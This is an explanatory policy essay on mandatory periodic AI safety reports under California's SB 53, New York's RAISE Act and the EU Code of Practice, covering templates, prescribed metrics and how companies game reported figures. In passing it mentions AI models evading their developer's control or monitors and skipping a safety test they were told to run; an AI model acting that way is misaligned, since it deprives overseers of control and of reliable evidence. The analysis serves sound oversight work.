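# Standard templates and fixed metrics in mandatory periodic safety reports by AI developers

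## What a standard safety report is, and how reported figures are gamed

A periodic safety report is a report on safety that a company files at set intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Nuclear plant operators, drug manufacturers and banks all file reports of roughly this kind, and lawmakers have begun to require them from the companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers. The AI rules mostly leave the content to the company. California's SB 53, for instance, requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not yet released. But the law does not specify what information about internal use the developer should disclose, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers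 Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

A much stricter regulator could issue a template, which is a set form with compulsory headings or data fields, and could also dictate how to calculate the figures in it. These rules could make the reports harder to game, where gaming means improving a reported figure without improving the safety behind it. They could also add to the reporting burden, which is the staff time and money spent collecting, checking and filing the information.

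Unlike a periodic safety report, an incident report is triggered by a particular event, and the company must file it within a set time afterwards. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists incidents and near misses separately from risk assessments. It also notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports of harm, does not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. A developer could go a year without a reportable incident while its models became steadily more dangerous. Its periodic safety report would still fall due, and would at least have to address the risks its models pose.

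A periodic safety report also differs from a system card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model to describe its capabilities, testing and safeguards. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before release, the card comes six months late for anyone worried about internal use. A quarterly report is due whether or not a model has been released, so it avoids that delay. It also lets readers compare this spring's figure with last spring's, provided the figure measures the same thing both times.

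### Five degrees of standardisation

"Standardised" can mean anything from a shared list of headings to a formula with a threshold that triggers an alert. The table shows five degrees of standardisation, using the example of a regulator who wants to know how much of a developer's AI-written code is checked by a human.

| Degree | What the regulator fixes | What the developer still decides | What the form might contain |
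|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The due date and the general subject | Structure, content and measures | "Summarise your oversight of AI-written code" |
| Required headings | The topics | What to write under each, and whether to give numbers | A heading, "Human review of AI-written code" |
| Defined data fields | The items to fill in and their units | How to count each item | A box, "AI-written changes reviewed (%)" |
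| Prescribed metrics | Formula, population, time window and counting rules | How to do the work and keep the records | The same box, with a page of rules on how to fill it |
| Prescribed metrics with thresholds | All of that, plus a level that triggers action | How to do the work and keep the records | The same box and rules; below 90%, inspectors visit |

A regulator can fix a report's data fields, their order and their units without prescribing the metrics. Every developer then enters a percentage in the same field. The percentages look comparable but aren't, because each is based on a developer-chosen metric, a measure that the company selected and defined for itself.

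Adding a threshold also turns a measure into a target. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on hospital waiting times in New Zealand, explains the difference. Hospitals need a measure of how long patients spend in the emergency department in order to run it safely. A target is a constraint that someone outside imposes, using the measure to promote an aim, and it rarely expresses that aim directly. New Zealand's target concerned six-hour stays, for example, but the aim was not to make every patient wait six hours. The commentary also accepts that studies of such targets found real improvements alongside the distortions, so the case against thresholds is not simple. But thresholds do make more depend on a single number, and two well-known "laws" concern what happens then.

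### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law came out of an episode at the Bank of England, where Charles Goodhart was then an economist. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that work he and colleagues published in 1970 found a fairly stable statistical relationship between how much money people held and other economic variables, such as incomes and interest rates. The Bank came to prefer a broad measure of money called £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. It also used the apparent stability as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the amount of money if the relationship held.

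Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributed much of this to banks now being free to compete for deposits. They offered such high rates that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. Each loan redeposited this way added to £M3 without financing any spending. The narrower measure, M1, behaved as before. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

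He turned the observation into a joke in a footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of auditing in British universities.

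The original is more careful than the slogan. It concerns the relationship between two things, which for a safety report are the reported figure and the actual safety of the system. The figure may have tracked safety well for years while nothing depended on it, but that is weak evidence that it will keep doing so once a regulator acts on it. On the other hand, "will tend to" allows for exceptions, and the law had no deep theory behind it. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online repost of an entry that Goodhart wrote in the first person, describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. The entry adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that it has succeeded, so they may look away when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

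Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law in the same decade. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

His police example shows both. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Officers could raise it by not writing down a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the case, and this was hard to detect because no independent record of complaints existed. The pressure also corrupted justice itself. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of old unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed, and these confessions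 raised the clearance rate.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought some official statistics, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, had remained fairly reliable, and he wanted researchers to find out why. These exceptions matter to anyone designing a report, because if every indicator failed equally, there would be no reason to prefer one design to another.

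### Five kinds of gaming

"Gaming" covers several quite different acts, and a fixed definition is a good remedy for only some of them.

The easiest way to game a reported figure is to choose a favourable definition. A developer that writes its own metric can calculate the figure three ways and report the most flattering result without including a false number. A prescribed metric prevents this because the developer no longer chooses the definition.

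A company can also leave out bad results, for example by running a test ten times and reporting only the best run, or by dropping an awkward product from the count. A definition helps if it requires the company to include every run and every product, because an omission is then a breach of the rules rather than a choice the company is free to make. But a reader who sees nine results still can't tell that there was a tenth, which is the same problem as with the unrecorded police complaint.

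One way to game reported figures is to move cases across a threshold or a reporting date. An event on the last day of March is reported as happening in April, or a serious fault is classed as moderate. Tight rules on dates and categories can in principle prevent much of this, but a threshold also creates the temptation to do it. Health services offer a lot of evidence on how organisations respond. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* looks at flu vaccination among staff of Britain's National Health Service, under schemes in which organisations collect and report their own data. An organisation that expects to narrowly miss a target may take special steps to reach it. If enough of them succeed, the reported figures bunch at the target value, which the study calls a threshold effect.

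Bunching does not prove cheating, since the special steps might consist of vaccinating more people. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* found a threshold effect at the level where a financial penalty applied. This could be harmless, because it doesn't rule out a general improvement, or hospitals could be spending effort on manipulating their waiting lists and ordering patients by distance from the deadline instead of clinical need. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* provides less ambiguous evidence. It reports that hospitals did game the target in the three years after its introduction, and that organisations get better at gaming such a target the longer it stays in place. It also suggests that senior managers' strategies may matter far more than individual clinicians' morals. If organisations in other industries also get better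 at gaming over time, a metric's success in its first year is weak evidence that it will still work in its fifth.

Even a precise definition cannot stop a company from recording false data, such as writing 95 when the true figure is 60. The way to stop this is to check the figure against records or tests that the company does not control. A precise definition still makes that check easier. Two people who count the same records by the same rules should get the same total, so a discrepancy points to error or fraud. Under a loose definition, the company can always reply that it counted differently.

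Finally, a company can improve the activity that a metric covers at the expense of activities it doesn't cover. Overall safety may then fall even though the reported figure is accurate and the improvement is real. Defining the measured activity better does not prevent this. *What's measured is what matters*, a paper on targets in the English health service, calls the underlying assumption synecdoche, taking a part to stand for the whole.

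### Why strong incentives pull effort away from what nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a precise economic account of that last kind of gaming. It starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. The paper's model shows the conditions under which the critics are right.

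An employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent") who divides effort between a task that the employer can measure, t₁, and one that it cannot, t₂. The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays a wage of αx + β. The fixed part is β, and α is the strength of the incentive. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best value of α is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

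B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms describe how the worker's personal cost of effort curves as effort rises, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. The denominator makes the best incentive weaker when the measure is noisier, which earlier models had already shown. The numerator is new, and it equals the gain on the first task minus the loss on the second. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort.

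Suppose, for illustration, that B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 5. If the two tasks do not compete at all, the numerator is 3. If each extra unit of work on the measured task displaces half a unit of work on the other, the numerator falls to 0.5. If it displaces 0.8 units, the numerator is −1, and the employer would do best to discourage measured performance. Measuring the first task more precisely would not make the incentive positive, because σ² appears only in the denominator.

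Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, would draw all of the builder's attention to the deadline.

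A regulator doesn't pay wages, but fines, inspections and bad publicity can play the role of α, and the effect should be in the same direction. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about fixed pay assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and divide it up as the employer prefers. This may not hold for AI developers. It fits a developer that cares about safety for its own sake, but any other developer would neglect the unmeasured work anyway, so removing the pressure on the measured part would gain nothing. The model also allows for other remedies. Factories that pay by the piece tend to inspect quality carefully at the same time, and an employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

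### An invented example: reviewing code that AI writes

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose, among other things, what proportion of changes to their model-training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods. Suppose a regulator asked only for the proportion, as a data field on a form. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose AI writes 10,000 code changes for a developer in one quarter. Human experts fully review 4,000 of them, look briefly at another 3,000, and don't check the remaining 3,000 before they are merged. If the report asks for the percentage of changes reviewed by humans, the developer could enter 40% or 70%, depending on whether a brief look counts as a review.

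| How the developer counts | Calculation | Figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews only, all changes | 4,000 / 10,000 | 40% |
| Full reviews only, unchecked changes excluded as "minor" | 4,000 / 7,000 | 57% |
| Full reviews and brief looks, all changes | 7,000 / 10,000 | 70% |
| Full reviews and brief looks, unchecked changes excluded as "minor" | 7,000 / 7,000 | 100% |

Each of these is arithmetically correct, and a company could defend any of them in a meeting. The last is the most troubling because it leaves out unchecked changes, so a developer following that rule would report 100% however little it reviewed.

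Four counting rules would make 40% the only valid answer. The total includes every AI-written change that enters the listed codebases, even minor ones. A review counts only if a qualified person has read every altered line and recorded an approval. The approval must come before the change takes effect; otherwise the developer could check 1,500 of the remaining changes just before the filing date and report 55%. Each change counts toward the quarter in which it took effect.

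The regulator could equally have decided that brief looks count, which would make the reported figure 70%. A fixed definition removes the developer's discretion, but the regulator may still choose a poor one. If the form required all three counts (4,000, 3,000 and 3,000), readers could calculate whichever percentage they cared about.

Even so, the developer controls how its engineers and models divide their work into changes. If it splits each fully reviewed change in two, it has 8,000 reviewed changes out of 14,000, and the figure rises from 40% to 57% with no extra reviewing. Weighting changes by the number of altered lines would stop this trick, but it would also give a thousand lines of routine formatting more weight than one line that switches off a safeguard.

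Suppose there is now a threshold of 90%, and a full review takes half an hour, so the 4,000 reviews took 2,000 hours of expert time. If the next quarter also brings 10,000 changes and the developer hires nobody, it can still reach 90% by spreading the same 2,000 hours over 9,000 reviews, at a little over 13 minutes each. As long as the reviewers look at every line before they approve, the developer has broken no rule and falsified no record. The reported figure has more than doubled, while the total time spent on review has stayed the same. This might even be an improvement, if a quick read of nearly everything catches more than a careful read of less than half. The percentage doesn't show whether it does. To find out, an outsider would have to properly review a sample of the approved changes again and count what the first reviewers had missed.

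## California and New York: quarterly summaries without a set form

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must send the state periodic safety reports. A single sentence of the statute, section 22757.12(d), sets out this duty (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own internal use of frontier models.

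"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
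- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

So a developer doesn't have to summarise everything that goes wrong when its staff use its models. If a model skips a safety test it was told to run, that belongs in the summary only if the developer's assessment connects it to harm on this scale.

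### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

A large developer has to produce four kinds of document under the act, and the internal-use summary is the least specified of them.

| Document | When it is due | What the act fixes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Always online; reviewed at least once a year | Ten topics | Anyone |
| Transparency report | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Seven items, plus four summaries for large developers | Anyone |
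| Critical safety incident report | Usually within 15 days of discovery | Four items | State officials, and bodies they pass it to |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The subject | Officials with a specific need to know |

The framework is the company's own rulebook for catastrophic risk. Its ten topics include the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The company chooses the thresholds, but it must comply with the framework it has written. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore loosen an inconvenient threshold, provided it does so publicly and gives a reason.

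Most of the seven items in the transparency report are ordinary product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. They can put all of this in a system card. The act encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require them.

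On the five-degree scale set out earlier, the framework and most of the transparency report have required headings. The incident report has simple data fields for the date and for whether the incident involved internal use, plus two short explanations. The internal-use summary is free text. California therefore requires more structure in a report filed after an incident than in the quarterly summary, which might come early enough to help prevent one.

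Section 22757.12(d) leaves another gap because it requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment, but not to carry one out. That duty comes indirectly from the developer's framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, and which the company must follow. If a framework promises an assessment every six months, there may be nothing to summarise in the other two quarters. But the framework is public, so outsiders can see how often the company has promised an assessment.

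A developer can also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable" schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. It doesn't need the office's approval, and the act doesn't define "reasonable". The Attorney General could presumably argue in court that a yearly summary is too infrequent for models that change every few months, but the state would have to bring the case.

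The hypothetical developer with AI-written code changes could therefore report a review rate of 40%, or 100% if it classed the unchecked changes as minor and excluded them. It could also switch definitions between quarters or leave the figure out. Section 22757.12(d) doesn't rule out any of these choices, so the only obstacle would be the act's separate ban on misleading statements.

### "Mandatory, standardized, and objective"

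The legislature seems to have wanted something stricter. In its findings, the preamble that explains why a law is needed, it said that not all developers reported consistently and sufficiently. It concluded that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". Findings can help a court interpret an ambiguous provision, but they don't by themselves determine what a company must file.

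The operative text makes reporting mandatory but standardises the reports only through the lists of topics in the table, and it contains no objective measure of safety. Two developers could both comply fully, and a reader comparing their summaries might still be unable to tell which company was running the greater risk.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the measures out of a statute, since the same findings describe frontier AI as rapidly evolving and a metric written into law stays there until legislators amend it. SB 53 illustrates the difficulty because it does define one quantity fairly closely. Its 10²⁶ threshold has a unit and a counting rule, under which the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This is close to a prescribed metric, but it determines which companies the law covers and does not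 measure how safe they are.

The act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions that determine coverage, including that number. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. The recommendations go to the legislature, which would still have to change the law. SB 53 sets up no such review for the contents of the internal-use summary, although the same procedure would suit a safety metric quite well. An agency could propose a definition, revise it each year and keep a record of the changes, so that readers would know when two figures were no longer comparable.

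### Who reads the summaries, and who could catch a misleading one

The Office of Emergency Services must set up a confidential channel for the summaries and restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. The legislature exempted them because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern has some merit, since a frank account of how a model evaded its monitors could help someone trying to make another model do the same.

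Confidentiality makes gaming harder to notice, because only a few officials can check the summaries. If the reports were published, a researcher comparing them might spot that a company had changed its definition between two quarters, and a rival might point out that the headline figure left out half the work. Large developers have owed summaries since the act took effect in January 2026, but the public has no right to see whether they contain any numbers. A company could publish its own summaries, since the confidentiality rules bind only the state.

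SB 53 doesn't clearly oblige officials to compare the internal-use summaries either. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents and, from 2027, produce an annual anonymized report on those incidents, but the act imposes neither duty for the summaries. It also lets the office and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may share. These omissions may be drafting oversights, and officials can still read the summaries they receive.

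A company that fails to send a compliant summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the biggest developers the share is much smaller, so bad publicity probably matters more to them than the fine. Because the law does not prescribe what a summary must contain, it would be hard to prove that a thin one was noncompliant.

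The ban on misleading statements is more useful. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the invented developer reports a review rate of 95% when the true rate is 60%. If the figure matters to the risk, that looks like a clear breach. Now suppose it reports 100% after excluding the unchecked changes. It has a good defence if it explains the exclusion. If it hides the exclusion, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that the omission was misleading and that the company's definition was unreasonable. Under a prescribed metric, the court would only have to decide whether the company had followed the counting rules.

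The state would still need evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any passages they redact from published documents, but this rule doesn't cover the records behind a confidential summary. The law does protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A safety researcher who knew that a figure was misleading would probably qualify, but a software engineer who had watched colleagues approve code without reading it might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

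Whistleblowers can expose false data that no template would reveal, but they are a poor substitute for routine verification because someone has to notice the problem and risk their career to report it.

### New York copies the sentence and adds a regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 addressed this by bringing the act into line with California's. They adopted California's sentence on the internal-use summary, which contains hardly any detail.

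The enacted text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to submit "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk", in nearly the same words as California's law. The findings also match California's. New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill behind the amendments, calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" but sets no format or metric for the summary.

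The two states differ in what the regulator can do. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a schedule other than quarterly. The office may pass summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. From 2028 it must produce an annual report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could in principle cover trends in the summaries, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security.

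The summaries are meant to be exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 1421, and the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. Someone might use this mismatch to try to obtain a summary, but the attempt would probably fail because section 1422 also requires the office to receive the summaries confidentially and limit access to them.

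A more important difference is that New York's regulator can make rules. The January bill authorised it to adopt regulations and to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final law grants rulemaking authority. The regulator could therefore probably introduce a template, and perhaps a few prescribed metrics, without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services express power to make regulations for only one purpose, which is to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as equivalent to the state's own. The office could perhaps add questions to its submission channel, but a developer might dispute whether it had to answer them.

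New York's regulator is a new body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It is still small, and Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, about three months before the law takes effect. The developers must share its running costs.

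An office this size has a practical reason to want a common format. If five companies each sent 20 pages of free text every quarter, someone would have to read 400 pages a year to find comparable passages, and there might not be any. With fixed fields, the same person could put the answers in a spreadsheet and use the time saved to check any that looked odd. But the office might then stop reading anything that didn't fit in the spreadsheet.

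DIGIT has opened a portal through which large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Its guidance makes the internal-use summaries due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The first full quarter under the law ends on 31 March 2027, so the summaries for it should arrive by 30 April. If each summary covers the quarter that has just ended, every developer will report on the same three months unless it has agreed another schedule. A common period is a modest but useful piece of standardisation, because a company that picks its own dates can end a period just before a bad week, and companies with different periods are hard to compare even if they count in the same way.

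The RAISE Act does provide for one set form. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large developers must file a disclosure statement "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office" and renew it at least every two years. It covers the company's names, addresses, significant owners and contact people. A company that doesn't file it, or doesn't correct false information in it, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The regulator thus has an explicit mandate to standardise information about who owns an AI company, but it would have to use its general rulemaking power to standardise information about what the company's models are doing internally.

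The maximum penalty for other violations by a large developer, including failure to send a compliant summary, is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

If New York issues a template, it may also affect reporting in California. The two duties are so alike that a developer covered by both could send both states the same document, and would have little reason to write a vaguer version for California. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. Common fields would make this exchange more useful, since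 officials could combine figures from reports filed in different states.

Even if a federal reporting law passed, developers would still have to submit their quarterly summaries unless Congress also overrode the state laws. Both states allow their regulators to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but only for incident reports.

### Outside checks

Neither state's law requires anyone outside the company to check an internal-use summary before the company files it. New York has come closest to creating a body that might do so. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that Hochul announced a research centre on 10 November 2026 whose staff will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them into producing dangerous results. The centre, at Binghamton University, will also help DIGIT review the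 safety frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Testing a model is a good way to check its developer's claims. If a developer says in its transparency report that a released model refuses to help with biological weapons, the centre's scientists can ask the model for such help and see whether it refuses. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. The internal-use summary is largely about those models. Even with access to the model, the centre couldn't confirm how many code changes a human had reviewed, because that evidence is in the company's records.

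Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to those of California and New York, and The Paypers reports that it adds independent safety compliance audits. An auditor who can see internal records could catch a developer that reported 95% when the true figure was 60%. With access to the complete records, the auditor might also find the tenth test result that the developer had left out.

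But a compliance audit doesn't make a figure meaningful if the company chose the definition. An auditor of the invented developer could check every entry, confirm that all 7,000 changes in the company's total had received at least a brief look, and certify the 100% figure. The auditor could object only if a standard required the company to include the other 3,000 changes in its total. A prescribed metric and an audit are therefore more useful together than separately.

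Two California bills from 2025 focused on auditors. SB 813 proposed that the Attorney General designate private expert bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. Neither prescribed a safety metric for developers' reports. Under SB 813, the expert bodies would have had much influence over the standards, which could have kept the measures more current than a statute could. This could also have let developers choose the most lenient certifier, unless the state supervised the certifiers closely.

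*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a California report of November 2026, recommends state baseline standards and independent verifiers. The recommendation isn't binding, but baseline standards would let auditors check a developer against something other than its own framework. Whether the standards also produced comparable figures would depend on how precisely the state wrote them. If a standard required only "adequate human review", the invented developer could still report any of its four percentages.

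The report also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This is closer to a prescribed metric than anything in the summary provisions of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though it would need rules for what to count. An AI system that writes training code is presumably automating development, but it is less clear whether the total should include the computing power used to train that system, or to run experiments that a human designed and an AI carried out. A company's figure could vary several times over depending on what is counted.

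It would also measure exposure to a risk, not how well the company controls it. A developer whose figure doubled might have automated its research recklessly, or it might have bought more chips and supervised their use as carefully as before. But computing power is easier to verify than most things a developer could report about its internal use, because data centres keep usage and billing records. Where another company owns the data centre, a verifier could compare the developer's figure with records that the developer doesn't control.

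## European Union: required headings for AI models, fixed tables for online platforms

The European Union expects a much fuller safety report from AI developers than California or New York does, but it also leaves most of the measuring to the developers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" on the EU market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

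The Act does not specify the methods, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it. One of the Code's three chapters, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. Its seventh commitment commits developers that sign to send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

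The first version is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, so it resembles a system card. But the developer must usually update it at least every six months while the model is among the company's most capable, which makes it a periodic safety report as well.

### The Model Report, measure by measure

| Measure | What the Code prescribes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Model description | Design, abilities, uses, versions and intended behaviour | The principles the model should follow |
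| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, and when they would stop being so | How much risk is acceptable |
| 7.3 Risk assessment and mitigation | Test results, risk estimates, safeguards and plans | Tests, scoring methods, units and safeguards |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators, or reasons for having none | The evaluators |
| 7.5 Changes in the risk landscape | Developments that affect how to manage risk | Which developments to describe |
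| 7.6 Updates | Triggers, a six-month limit and a log of changes | Whether a trigger has occurred |
| 7.7 Delivery | Deadlines, and access for the AI Office without redactions | Very little |

Measure 7.1 includes the model specification, a document that sets out the principles a model should follow, which of them take priority, and which topics it should refuse to help with. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests that an official could look for omissions by comparing the specification with the company's advertisements, its safety framework and the tests in the Model Report. If a company advertised a model for laboratory work but its specification never mentioned biology, the official would have good reason to ask why.

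The developer must also describe how it has used the model, including to build, oversee or test other models. The invented developer from earlier sections would therefore have to disclose that AI writes much of its code. It wouldn't have to give a review rate, and if it gave one, it could pick any of its four percentages.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Code covers internal use, though less clearly than the state laws do. However, a new model's report is due only when the model goes on the market, so a developer may use the model internally before reporting on it. The paper notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. The report on an earlier model might give the AI Office some warning, because it must outline how the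 developer's more advanced models may differ.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and update the report if one of them occurs. For instance, a developer might write that the risk is acceptable as long as nobody has found a reliable way around its filter for questions about pathogens. The rule is clever because the developer has to decide in advance what will trigger an update. But the developer also has a reason to word the conditions vaguely, so that it rarely has to update the report.

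The justification relies on thresholds in the company's safety framework. For four risks (mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), the Code requires the company to define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The company decides where each tier begins, but the tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

Existing frameworks give some idea of how companies use this freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

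These scores rate companies' documents, and a company may manage risk better than its documents suggest. The criteria also hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. Still, a regulator reading a Model Report has to work from what the company wrote. If a threshold is "severe uplift to an attacker", two honest officials could disagree about whether the same test results show that the model has crossed it.

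Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. The Code should make this easier to spot, because it requires a log of how and why each framework and Model Report has changed.

### Test results without a common test

Measure 7.3 contains the Code's most detailed reporting rules. A developer must provide all results of model evaluations that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so running a relevant test ten times and reporting only the most favourable run would break the rule. The developer must also explain what the tests involved, how it scored them, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance.

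But the Code doesn't name the tests or fix the scoring. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each task in a hacking test on each independent attempt. If the developer allows one attempt per task, the expected score is 30%. If it allows ten and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the same model's expected score is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The Code requires developers to explain their method, so a careful reader would know which one was used, but could not convert one score into the other to compare two developers without the underlying data. Proposed templates such as STREAM would standardise more of what developers disclose about their tests.

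The risk estimates vary even more in form. A developer may express an estimate as a single word such as "moderate", as a matrix of likelihood and impact, or as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. The Code accepts all of these, so the AI Office could receive "moderate" from one company and "1–2%" from another.

The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge some of the evidence themselves and check whether the developer's summary is flattering. But if the model did something alarming in 2% of its test runs, five random samples would have only about a 10% chance of including a case. It would take roughly 150 samples to raise that chance to 95%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would be wise to do so whenever a rare failure could be serious. The developer also draws the samples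 itself, so the office has to trust that they are random or obtain the full records.

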